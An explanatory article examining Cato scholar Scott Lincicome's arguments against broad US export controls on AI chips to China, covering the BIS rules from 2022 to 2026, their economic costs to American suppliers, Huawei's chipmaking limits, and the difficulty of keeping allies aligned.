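# Scott Lincicome on the Costs of US Chip Export Controls Against China

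## Who is Scott Lincicome, and which chip controls does he criticise?

Scott Lincicome is a trade lawyer and policy scholar at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. Since 2022 he has argued that the United States restricts the sale of advanced computer chips to China more widely than its security requires, and at too high a cost to itself. President Biden's administration introduced the restrictions in October 2022 and later tightened them. President Trump's administration has tightened some and loosened others, and since August 2025 it has claimed a share of the revenue from certain sales it allows. Lincicome accepts controls on the goods that matter most to security, but objects to how far the restrictions reach beyond those goods and to the discretion they give officials.

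Scott Lincicome is the Cato Institute's vice president of general economics and of its Herbert A. Stiefel Center for Trade Policy Studies, according to his staff profile. He worked at Cato as a research assistant from 1998 to 2001, then spent two decades at the law firm White & Case, where he litigated trade disputes and advised multinational companies on trade rules. He now also teaches at Duke University's law school. His degrees are in political science and law, though newspapers that reprint him sometimes call him an economist.

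Most readers know Lincicome through his journalism. The Dispatch's *Scott Lincicome* lists him as the writer of the newsletter Capitolism. He was still contributing to the magazine in April 2026, when he attacked the hidden costs of a complicated tax code in *Americans Paid Billions this Tax Day* (Lincicome, 2026). He also writes columns for Bloomberg Opinion. In one, *The world's dumbest tariff has been revealed*, he argued that US tariffs on aluminium made matters worse once war with Iran threatened supplies of the metal. Trump had set those tariffs at 10% for most countries in 2018 and raised them to 50% in 2025, citing national security. In much of his work, Lincicome argues that a measure officials defend on security grounds leaves the country both less secure and poorer. In an interview for The UnPopulist's *Free Trade Is Flourishing, Just Not in America*, he said protectionism also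 brings corruption and isolation.

This reflects his general view that open trade and private investment strengthen America more than tariffs, subsidies or state ownership do. In *The True Scandal of the Nvidia Saga*, a Bloomberg Opinion column of November 2026, Lincicome (2026) applied that view to the federal government's new practice of buying stakes in companies. He cited Cato's count of equity deals with 41 firms since June 2025 and called on the government to sell its stakes at once.

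Lincicome also opposed the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which set aside about $39 billion to subsidise chip plants in the United States. He argued that chipmakers were already putting private money into American plants and that federal grants would come with political conditions. He distrusts both subsidies and export controls because they replace a firm's judgement about where to build or sell with an official's.

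Lincicome makes an exception for security. In the November column he called guarding it "an appropriate government role" and argued for "narrowing government involvement to only the most serious items", saying that a short list of controls works better and does less economic and political damage. He did not say there which chips he counts as the most serious items, which matters because the government's case for the controls depends on the claim that advanced AI chips as a class are serious enough.

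### What the controls cover, and how they reach Taiwan

An AI chip is a processor that does very large numbers of simple calculations at once, which training and running an AI model requires. Developers link thousands of these chips in data centres, and the total calculating capacity available to a developer is called compute. The American companies Nvidia and AMD design many of the best AI chips.

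An export control is a rule that forbids selling a listed product to certain buyers or countries, or requires a government licence to do so. Most of these products are dual-use goods, meaning that they have both civilian and military uses. *Sex, lies, and export controls* (Needham, 2026) quotes the US International Trade Administration's description of them as "items with commercial uses that can also be used in conventional arms", among other things. AI chips fit this description unusually well. The same chip can train a customer-service chatbot or a system that picks out targets in drone footage, and no one can tell which from the hardware. Knowing who first bought the chip isn't enough either, since the buyer can resell it or rent out time on it.

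The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. It keeps a list of controlled products, each with a code. The code, the destination, the buyer and the intended use determine whether a sale needs a licence. If it does, the exporter applies to BIS, which consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy and then approves the sale, approves it with conditions, or refuses it. The standard BIS applies to these applications determines much of the policy. Under a "presumption of denial" it refuses unless the applicant can show strong reason for an exception, while under "case-by-case review" it weighs each sale on its merits. By changing the standard, BIS can turn something close to a ban into a permitted trade, or the reverse, without removing any chips from the list.

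The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology. This matters for AI chips because Nvidia designs its chips in California but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of them in Taiwan, so they can be shipped to China without passing through the United States. Under the version of the rule for advanced chips, a foreign-made chip falls under US law if its performance puts it in a controlled class and if either the chip or the essential equipment in the plant that made it is the direct product of certain American software or technology. TSMC's plants contain American machines, and chip designers everywhere use American software, so in practice the rule covers nearly every advanced chip. A company shipping such a chip from Taiwan to China needs a BIS licence, just as an exporter in California would. The rule also stops a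 Chinese company from designing a controlled chip and having TSMC manufacture it.

The US government hopes the controls will slow China's military and AI progress. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the effort since 2022 as an attempt to limit the compute available to Chinese companies for building and running the most advanced AI models, "for military and civilian purposes". The case is reasonable on its face, because algorithms and data cross borders easily, but frontier models also need many chips, which are physical objects, and very few companies can make the best ones. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States could no longer be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in such technologies and had to keep "as large of a lead as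 possible".

The word "civilian" in the law firm's description shows where Lincicome and the government disagree. If the purpose were only to keep chips out of weapons, a short list of products and military buyers might be enough. But if the purpose is to hold back Chinese AI as a whole, because a strong civilian model is itself a military asset, the controls have to be broad to work. Anyone arguing for narrower controls then has to address that purpose as well as the method.

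### From the first controls to the H20

BIS issued the first of the present controls on 7 October 2022. They required a licence for chips that exceeded limits on both calculating speed and the rate of data transfer between chips, and they also covered the machines for making advanced chips. Nvidia's two leading AI chips, the A100 and the H100, exceeded both limits, so Nvidia made versions with slower data links and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. These complied with the rules but kept most of the calculating power.

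In October 2023 BIS dropped its link-speed test. The new rule used total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Any chip that scored 4,800 or more was controlled, and a second test, of performance per unit of chip area, covered some weaker chips. The controls now included the A800 and H800. BIS also extended the licence requirement to several dozen more countries to hinder diversion, the movement of controlled chips to a forbidden buyer through a third party or third country.

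Nvidia again designed a chip to stay within the limits, the H20. It performs about 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of roughly 2,370, about half the main threshold. But the H20 also has fast memory, which matters a great deal for running a trained model and which the thresholds did not count. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China too. This amounted to a ban, which lasted about three months, until Nvidia announced in July that officials had promised to grant the licences. In August, as Lincicome recounts, Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of the revenue from certain AI chip sales to China.

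A more ambitious scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, failed in the same months. The Biden administration had issued the rule in its last days, and it would have created a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers and controlled some AI models themselves. Companies and allied governments protested. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, but what the replacement would be remained unclear for a year and a half.

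### The H200 and the rules of 2026

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% going to the government. The H200 scores about 15,800 on the measure that BIS uses, nearly seven times as much as the H20, which the same administration had blocked eight months earlier. A BIS rule of January 2026 put the decision into effect by moving chips in the H200's class from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Its conditions included testing by an independent laboratory in the United States and a cap that tied the volume sold to China to the volume sold at home. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation newer, stayed off limits. The result resembled the policy of staying a generation or so ahead, which Sullivan had set aside in 2022.

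The next change tightened the controls instead. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a rule on remote access, which took effect three days later. It addresses Chinese companies that rent computing time on American chips in data centres abroad, for example in Malaysia, so that no chip enters China. The press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule is meant to stop companies from using such arrangements to get around the existing restrictions on shipments. It also says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which is odd because BIS normally writes its own regulations.

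According to Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a combined score of 12 million, or about 760 H200s, a small number for a modern AI data centre. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading the work over linked sites. Those already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

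The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion, but exempts qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the controls on AI models, and keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The law firm considers some of the rule's claims about whether earlier remote-access arrangements were legal open to challenge. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027.

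Congress has also been trying to write its own controls into law. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported a move in July to add three measures aimed at China to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported that Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got his bill into the Senate's version the same month. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, compared the texts that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed by mid-October.

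Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, sets out the terms of the three bills as they stood on 4 December:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, restrict remote access, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for AI chips sent abroad.
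- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and would give allied governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

On 3 December Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last one the sponsors needed to attach the measures to the defence bill. Congressional leaders had not yet released the bill's final text, and neither chamber had voted on it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared before Scott's committee the same day. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that he acknowledged that computers containing Nvidia chips had been smuggled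 into China, but insisted that the company had followed the rules. Nvidia had by then stopped selling the H200 under licence in China.

Lincicome does not discuss these bills in his November column. They would make the controls broader and harder to undo, whereas he wants them narrowed. But they would also take some decisions away from the president and the Commerce Department, and in the column he blames "executive discretion and dealmaking" for much of what went wrong with Nvidia's sales to China.

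## When does he accept an export control, and what costs does he count against a broad one?

Lincicome set out his conditions for accepting an export control in *Course Correction*, a May 2023 Cato Institute paper he wrote with his colleague Clark Packard. Most of the paper is about tariffs, trade agreements, immigration and tax. Overall, Lincicome and Packard argue that the United States should outcompete China by staying open to trade, investment and skilled migrants, instead of copying Beijing's subsidies and restrictions. Export controls get only a few paragraphs, but these include a test that readers can apply to any particular rule.

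Packard and Lincicome think it reasonable to restrict exports of materials used only to make nuclear weapons. Such a ban ends hardly any ordinary trade, because almost nobody has a civilian use for them. They call the decision on chips "a muddier calculus" because chips have both civilian and military uses. Banning a type of chip also ends sales to companies with no military connection, and officials have to judge whether the military use they prevent is worth that loss. Packard and Lincicome still leave room for chip controls, and they propose five "guardrails" for deciding on them.

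### The five guardrails

Packard and Lincicome say officials should start by defining the security concern clearly and tying it closely to defence goods and services. They cite Trump's tariffs on imported steel and aluminium as an example of what happens when "national security" has no firm meaning. This guardrail restricts controls on AI chips less than it seems to, because a government that wants to hold back Chinese AI as a whole can say that its concern is defined but very broad.

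Officials should then weigh the security gain against the economic cost. The paper lists several costs: exporters lose foreign sales, other governments retaliate with controls that cut American firms off from supplies, and foreign companies may decide not to open operations in the United States. China retaliated in July 2023, two months after the paper appeared, by announcing restrictions on exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. China produces 90% of the world's gallium, according to *Collateral Damage*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies memo by Gupta, Borges and Palazzi.

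Even where the threat outweighs the cost, the paper advises against unilateral controls (those one country applies without the other supplier countries) "in all but the rarest of circumstances". If a Chinese buyer can get a similar product elsewhere, the American firm loses the sale with no gain in security. This argument is stronger for chipmaking machines, many kinds of which Dutch and Japanese companies sell, than for Nvidia's best chips, which have few substitutes. The foreign direct product rule also covers most of the substitutes made abroad.

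The fourth guardrail is procedural. Before imposing a control, the government should ask companies whether a lesser measure would reduce the risk. Afterwards, courts should hear appeals quickly, and the control should lapse on a set date (a sunset) unless officials renew it. Recent practice doesn't meet this standard. The remote-access rule of November 2026 took effect three days after BIS filed it, before public comment. The 18-month term of the ban in the AI Overwatch Act is a minimum, so it isn't a sunset.

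Finally, a control should be as narrow as possible. Packard and Lincicome note that serious scholars doubt whether sanctions, including export controls, still work after many years in force. They also say that overbroad controls led certain Chinese firms to hoard chips, which worsened the global shortage during the pandemic. That shortage came before the October 2022 rules, so the hoarding must have been a response to earlier restrictions, many of which applied to named companies. Gregory Allen reports in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* that Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, stockpiled several years' worth of American chips before officials closed gaps in the rules. A buyer who expects a control will stockpile whether it is narrow or broad, so the hoarding is better evidence against announcing controls slowly than against making them broad.

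Lincicome still held the narrow position in November 2026, when he called in a Bloomberg column for limiting controls to the most serious items. He added that all regulation, on security or anything else, should be "strictly necessary, objective and free of the loopholes" through which people enrich themselves. In 2023 he and Packard were mostly concerned with the costs to companies and their customers, while in 2026 he was writing about officials' financial ties to Nvidia and had more to say about favouritism. Neither the column nor the 2023 paper specifies which chips are serious enough to control.

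### From lost sales to lost research

Packard and Lincicome count lost foreign sales as a cost but don't trace the effects of that lost revenue. Elsewhere in *Course Correction*, they warn that antitrust action against large technology companies would reduce investment in research. A similar argument applies to export controls, and Gupta and colleagues develop it for chips.

A chip company has to pay engineers for years to design a product before it can sell any, and if it also manufactures, it has to build and equip plants. American semiconductor companies spent nearly $50 billion on capital in 2022. These costs are fixed, so they stay the same however many chips the company sells. A company that loses a large market has to cover them with fewer sales, which leaves less money to design the next chip.

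A hypothetical company spends $3 billion designing a chip, pays $1,000 to make each one, and charges $4,000. It sells 2 million, including 500,000 to China. The design cost is $1,500 a chip, so the full cost is $2,500 and the company makes a profit of $3 billion. If an export control ends the Chinese sales, the same $3 billion design cost is spread over 1.5 million chips, or $2,000 each. The full cost rises to $3,000 a chip and the profit falls to $1.5 billion, so losing a quarter of its sales halves the company's profit. If it puts half its profit into the next design, that budget shrinks from $1.5 billion to $750 million. A weaker design then sells less well, which cuts the following budget too. Gupta and colleagues call this worst case a "death spiral".

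The example assumes that the company can't sell the 500,000 chips to anyone else and that research money comes out of current profit. If the company's supplier can make only 1.5 million chips and customers outside China want them all, the control costs the company very little. And a company with plenty of cash can maintain its research budget and let shareholders bear the loss, although it might still cut back if it expects a smaller market for the next chip.

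### What happened to the suppliers

In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and two colleagues (2024) tested whether American companies find other buyers after BIS places their Chinese customers on its control lists. The best known of these lists is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods.

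To measure the effect on share prices, the economists used 250 events between 2010 and 2022 that affected 156 American suppliers. They estimated how each supplier's shares would normally have moved, given the wider market, and compared this with the actual movement from ten days before the announcement to twenty days after it. On average, the shares fell 2.5% more than expected, or $857 million for a typical supplier. The economists multiplied this amount by the number of suppliers to get a total of $130 billion, which therefore combines falls on many different dates.

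They also compared affected suppliers with other exporters to China in the same industry and of similar size, from three years before a listing to three years after. Revenue at the affected suppliers fell by 8.6% and employment by 6.6%, relative to the other exporters. Banks lent the affected suppliers less and charged them more. The comparison leaves out 17 cases in which a later listing moved the supplier's share price more than the first did. The economists report similar but less precise results when they include those cases.

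The companies did not replace the customers they lost. Crosignani and colleagues found no increase in customers in the United States or allied countries over three years. Suppliers also withdrew from Chinese companies that BIS had not listed. They ended 50 to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers and formed 60 to 68% fewer new ones. The economists suggest that suppliers feared further controls, or liability if an unlisted customer passed goods on to a listed one.

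This supports Lincicome's point about costs but complicates his remedy. A listing is a fairly narrow control, since it names particular buyers and leaves the rest of the Chinese market open. Packard and Lincicome say that sanctions on specific firms can be legitimate. Yet the suppliers' caution spread the damage well beyond the listed firms. A short list of controlled products might cause less of this wider damage, if exporters trust it to stay short.

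The study's main results don't include research spending. They show no significant fall in capital spending, but that category covers plant and equipment, and most research appears elsewhere in a company's accounts. In *The Anatomy of Export Controls* (2024), a summary for the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, the same economists read the steady capital spending as a sign that controls hurt short-term profits more than long-term opportunities, which is some evidence against a death spiral.

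They also did not isolate the October 2022 chip rules. The 2.5% fall is an average over all the listings, though Gupta and colleagues present it as the market's response to the announcement of 7 October 2022. For October 2022 itself, they report that an index of the 30 largest American semiconductor companies fell 8% after the announcement and later recovered.

### A model of full decoupling

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, estimated the amount of lost research in November 2025. Its paper *Decoupling Risks* models four cases, in which American chip companies lose between a tenth and all of their revenue from China.

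| Case modelled by ITIF | China revenue lost | Lost sales in first year | Fall in research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full decoupling | 100% | $76.7 billion | about $14 billion |
| Half decoupling | 50% | $38.4 billion | about $7 billion |
| Quarter decoupling | 25% | $19.2 billion | about $3 billion |
| Entity List only | 10% | $7.7 billion | about $1 billion |

The figure of about $77 billion is everything that American chip companies sold in China in 2024, all of which a complete break would put at risk. ITIF states that the actual controls are limited and that full decoupling is hypothetical. The controls had left these sales alone, and two years after October 2022 American companies still supplied about half of China's demand for chips.

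ITIF's research figures assume that research spending falls in proportion to revenue. American chip companies spent 17.7% of their revenue on research in 2024, and ITIF multiplied the lost sales by that percentage. It considers this cautious, because companies tend to cut the percentage as well when revenue falls. But since the calculation assumes that research follows revenue, it can't show that it does. The model also assumes that the United States does not use the foreign direct product rule, so foreign rivals can take over the lost sales, with South Korean companies gaining the most at about $21 billion. The United States does use the rule for advanced AI chips, so a company such as TSMC can't simply take over those sales.

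### Toolmakers and Nvidia since 2022

Company results are a more direct test, though experts have read them differently. In CSIS's *Designing Out U.S. Technology*, William Reinsch judged after two years that the controls had reduced revenue only a little for chipmakers and more for toolmakers, which sell the machines that make chips. He expected the losses to grow as more chips became advanced enough for the rules to cover them. In *Balancing the Ledger*, three of his CSIS colleagues also called the effect on some toolmakers significant and warned of long-term harm to their research.

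By contrast, Allen found that revenue at the three largest American toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, grew faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024, though the 2024 figure is an estimate. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, from March 2025, reports that toolmakers at first warned of a death spiral, but that industry research suggested the first two years were very good for business.

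Hoarding probably explains much of this. Chinese chipmakers expected tighter controls and bought machines early, which may have reduced later sales. By the summer of 2024, several toolmakers' executives were telling investors that customers had stockpiled machines or that purchases would slow. Sales may also have risen less than they would have without controls, which would make Reinsch's judgement compatible with Allen's figures.

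Revenue also doesn't show the harm to American workers, because a company can keep its customers while jobs go to Singapore or Malaysia. Toolmakers increasingly supplied China from plants abroad, partly because some controls applied only to goods exported from the United States. In 2016 the three companies' sales of chipmaking equipment to China were 1.1 times the value of all such exports from the United States to China. By 2024, according to Allen, the ratio was 3.1.

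Nvidia, whose products are the main target of the AI chip controls, shows little sign of the damage in the imaginary example. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, up from $57.0 billion a year before. Even in that earlier quarter, its finance chief, Colette Kress, described sales of the H20 as "insignificant", as quoted in Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. The company now forecasts $130 billion for the next quarter, assuming no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of its regulatory filing.

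China had been an important market for Nvidia, whose annual report for the year to January 2025 shows $17.1 billion in revenue from China and Hong Kong, 13% of the total. The report also shows that research spending rose by about three-quarters in two years, from $7.3 billion to $12.9 billion, as the government tightened the controls. But when officials blocked the H20 chip in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use.

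Neither assumption in the imaginary example fits Nvidia today. Other customers want its chips, and it has raised its commitments to buy supplies from $279 billion to $390 billion. It isn't short of research money either. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the latest quarter, about two and a half times the roughly $11 billion it expects to spend next quarter on research, sales and administration combined. Extra revenue from China would more likely have gone to shareholders than to research.

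The rest of the industry has not had Nvidia's boom. China retaliated against Micron, an American maker of memory chips, by barring its products from important infrastructure in May 2023. Gupta and colleagues say the ban probably contributed to a 49% fall in Micron's revenue that financial year. The year ended in August, so the ban can explain only part of the fall, but Micron now intends to stop supplying server chips to China, according to ITIF. The argument that lost sales lead to less research is much more plausible for a company in Micron's position than for Nvidia.

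Supporters of the controls accept that companies lose money but dispute that this erodes their lead. In *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead*, Macchiavelli, one of the four economists who wrote the New York Fed report, argued that controls damage the companies whose technology they are supposed to protect. Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman of CSIS replied in the same exchange that what counts is American firms' position relative to their rivals. In their view, an American company can lose revenue and still extend its lead if the control slows its Chinese competitors more.

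In a related and deliberately extreme comparison, Allen points out that selling nuclear submarines to China would also bring in revenue for American research, yet nobody takes that as a reason to sell them. The comparison shows that lost revenue can't decide the matter alone, though it is unfair to Lincicome in one respect, because a submarine has no civilian use and his own guardrails would forbid the sale. His second guardrail requires officials to weigh lost revenue against the security gain, which for chips depends largely on how far the controls hold China back.

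## Do the controls hold China back, or do they speed its chipmaking, strain allies and leak?

The security gain from the controls depends first on what Chinese buyers do when they can't get Nvidia's chips. Critics expect these buyers to turn to Huawei, with the Chinese state paying for what the market won't. In their view, this speeds up indigenization, China's replacement of foreign chips and chipmaking tools with its own, and leaves the United States with a stronger rival and less leverage over it.

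*Course Correction*, Lincicome's 2023 paper with Clark Packard, makes a related argument about Trump's first-term tariffs rather than chips. Packard and Lincicome think the tariffs may have hardened attitudes in Beijing. But they also call many of Beijing's economic decisions "self-defeating for China in the long run". That view conflicts somewhat with the fear that controls will push China to make its own chips. If state-led industry wastes money as reliably as they believe, China may be a weaker competitor if it has to build a whole chip industry for itself.

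The Cato Institute argued directly in two blog posts that the controls push China to make its own chips, though the posts are better read as the institute's view than as Lincicome's. In a post on the October 2022 rules, it predicted that the controls would further convince Communist Party leaders of the need for technological self-reliance. In August 2025, it blamed a round of blacklisting that March for spurring Huawei to bring out its Ascend 910C and 920 chips. That is doubtful because a chip takes years to design, so a decision in March 2025 can at most have hurried products that were already well advanced.

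### Who started the drive for self-sufficiency?

The argument rests on a sound mechanism. Chinese developers had built their software around CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Switching to Huawei meant rewriting that software for a slower chip, so few companies had reason to do it. When controls take away the better option, Huawei gains customers it didn't have to win, money for research, and many engineers who find faults in its software. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* names Huawei as the main beneficiary of the controls and says its executives have openly acknowledged the part US policy played. An opinion piece, The Washington Times' *Air Force One diplomacy could reopen China American chips*, says Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market fell from 95% in 2022 to zero in 2025, but attributes the fall to Chinese restrictions as well as American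 ones.

Defenders of the controls answer that Beijing had decided to become self-sufficient in chips long before the US imposed the controls. An Asia Society article argues that America's "technology siege is working as intended". It dates China's pursuit of self-sufficiency to 2014 and puts the spending since then in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Gregory Allen of CSIS points to 2020, two years before the first controls on Nvidia's chips, when Beijing gave its industry three years to stop using any foreign technology, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Export Controls Have Helped Nvidia Stay Ahead of Chinese, Researcher Says* (2025).

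William Reinsch took a position between these in his two-year review for CSIS, arguing that the controls did not change China's policy of developing its own technology but "no doubt accelerated" it. This is probably right, but it leaves open how much they accelerated it and whether the extra effort made up for what China lost to the controls.

Huawei's history is the best evidence on whether the controls hold China back. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the State Department and on Biden's National Security Council, recounts it in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview from autumn 2025. Around 2019, Huawei had designed what was, on paper, the most powerful AI chip in the world, and TSMC made it in Taiwan. The United States then cut Huawei off from TSMC, so Huawei lost the means of making the leading chips it knew how to design. By McGuire's account, it made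 no AI chips again until 2024, and the one it then produced was substantially worse.

That history supports Lincicome's case more than McGuire might like, because the measure that did the damage targeted one company. But a ban on Huawei alone would have left every other Chinese designer free to use TSMC. The October 2022 rules closed that route by covering a class of chips regardless of who designed them.

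### Huawei's chips against Nvidia's

McGuire compares the two sides by the total compute they can produce, which is chip quality multiplied by quantity. He assumes, in Huawei's favor, that it can link many weaker chips together with no loss.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Best chip, autumn 2025 | Ascend 910C, slightly below Nvidia's H100 of 2022 on paper | About four times as powerful as the H100 |
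| Output in 2025 | 200,000 (US Commerce Department) to about 300,000 (implied by a Bloomberg report) | About 5 million |
| Planned chip for late 2027 | Roughly level with the H100 or better | About 26 times as powerful as Huawei's |
| Output in 2027 | About 200 million needed to match Nvidia | 7 to 8 million (McGuire's projection) |

On the 2025 figures, Nvidia made between 17 and 25 times as many chips as Huawei, each up to four times as powerful. If every chip had been its company's best model, Nvidia would have produced between 65 and 100 times as much compute. For 2027, McGuire multiplies Nvidia's projected output by 26 to get the figure of 200 million. He then assumes that 30% of Huawei's chips work when they leave the factory, that 75% of those survive packaging, and that half of China's advanced capacity goes to AI chips instead of phones. On those assumptions, Huawei would need 11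 million silicon wafers a year, compared with TSMC's entire output of 17 million.

McGuire argues that Huawei is stuck because it can't buy the right machines. Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon with light, and the finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which only machines from the Dutch company ASML provide. China has never been able to buy one. Its leading chipmaker, the state-backed SMIC, uses older machines that print with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and need several passes for the finest layers. This works, but according to the Asia Society article, SMIC's costs for its most advanced process are 40 to 50% higher than TSMC's, and it gets about a third as many usable chips per wafer.

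McGuire's forecast has weaknesses. It relies on product plans that both companies published more than a year ago, and Nvidia's worldwide supply is the wrong measure of what one country needs. McGuire concedes that China might make enough chips to support one serious AI company. Part of the widening gap also comes from Nvidia's own progress, which the controls did not cause. Chinese factories have made progress too. Foreign Policy In Focus' *The Chip War With China Is Failing* reports that Huawei is building plants in Shenzhen for 7-nanometre chips, and that SMIC has repeatedly pushed foreign machines beyond their rated limits. But McGuire thinks Huawei has stalled at 7 nanometres, so more plants would produce more chips without closing the gap in quality.

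A later estimate supports him on quantity. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, cites researchers who expected the January 2026 licensing rule to let China buy just under a million H200s. Chinese factories were expected to make less than half as many comparable chips that year.

Even if China is short of chips, the shortage may not hold back its AI, since Chinese developers have built competitive models with a fraction of the compute their American rivals use. The Asia Society article concedes that they have, but argues that the shortage limits companies when they try to serve a model to millions of customers. Zhipu AI, for example, had to cap new sign-ups for its coding product at 20% of their previous daily level after demand overwhelmed its servers.

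The shortage seems to affect training as well. Tang and Tran judge that H200 sales help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term. They also cite reports that customers linked to China have hidden behind intermediaries to rent computing power from cloud providers. Chinese developers would have little reason to do this if domestic chips met their needs.

### Would selling more chips slow China down?

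If controls speed up China's efforts to make its own chips, selling it chips should slow them. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* recommends letting Nvidia and AMD sell highly capable chips in China, though not their best, to weaken the economic incentive to develop competing chips. Otherwise, it warns, Huawei could catch up and then use its large base of phones and other devices to draw foreign customers into an all-Huawei system.

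The H200 decision came close to testing this, and Tang and Tran report that it did not appear to change China's push to build its own AI hardware and software. Beijing reportedly approved imports selectively, sometimes requiring buyers to buy a minimum share of domestic chips as well, and cautioned companies against buying foreign chips unless strictly necessary. Tang and Tran expect the H200 to be a "temporary bridge" while Chinese capacity grows.

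They were writing a month after the licensing rule, which is early to judge an industrial policy. Their finding also can't rule out lasting effects from the bans of 2022 and 2023, which selling chips in 2026 may not undo. China's government has watched Washington ban the H20, allow it again and then approve a far more powerful chip, so it has good reason to distrust the supply even when chips are on offer. The finding does weaken the case for loosening the controls now, which rests on the hope that Chinese companies will stay dependent on American chips.

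In *The End of Export Controls*, James Lewis of CSIS credits the joint American, Dutch and Japanese restrictions on chipmaking machines with setting China back years, but he thinks the restrictions on chips have only accelerated China's efforts to build its own industry. This view would suit Lincicome, because it points to a shorter list of controlled goods, backed by allies. But losing access to Nvidia's chips affects a Chinese company immediately, while losing access to a machine takes years to affect how many chips a factory makes, so anyone who thinks the next few years of AI development matter most will want both kinds of restriction.

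Both sides also have reasons to exaggerate. McGuire complains that American companies gained a motive to talk up Huawei once Washington began to allow exports of chips slightly better than China's best. He dismisses Jensen Huang's claim that China is "nanoseconds behind". Beijing also has a motive to portray the controls as futile. *Washington uses Nvidia’s Huang as political leverage to expand tech restrictions* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who warn that tighter curbs would speed up the development of domestic alternatives.

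### Allies with something to sell

Allied governments matter most for controls on chipmaking machines. If BIS bars an American company from selling a machine to a Chinese chipmaker, and a Japanese company sells one that does the same job, the chipmaker buys the Japanese machine. It may pay more or wait longer, but its factory runs. The American company loses the sale, and its competitor gains a customer who will need parts and servicing for years. Packard and Lincicome warned of this when they wrote that unilateral controls risk "diverting trade to a less-efficient producer".

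Much the same happened after October 2022. The Diplomat (2024) describes a months-long struggle to persuade allies to adopt matching controls, during which Dutch and Japanese companies delivered record quantities of the tools that American companies could no longer sell. Equipment exports from Singapore also rose. American toolmakers have plants there, so some of the business that left the United States probably stayed with American companies.

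The Cato Institute's post on the 2022 rules warned that acting alone might antagonise the allies Washington needed. It also quoted Ryan Hass, a former China director at the National Security Council, who thought the government had decided to move first and accept the cost to show it was serious. On that reading, the US gave up sales to help build a coalition, and the coalition did form. Japan's controls on 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment took effect in July 2023, and the Dutch government began requiring licences for ASML's more advanced DUV machines that September. If Lewis is right about their effect, the controls on chipmaking machines are the policy's clearest success and come closest to meeting Packard and Lincicome's condition.

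Such a coalition is hard to hold together. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) draw on the history of CoCom, the committee the United States and its allies used to restrict sales to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. They argue that control regimes tend to grow, and that growth weakens enforcement and gives allies a reason to defect. Jake Sullivan had promised a "high fence around a small yard", meaning strict controls on a few technologies with military uses and open trade in everything else. Lind and Mastanduno write that the controls expanded dramatically under Biden, and they see early signs of further expansion under Trump.

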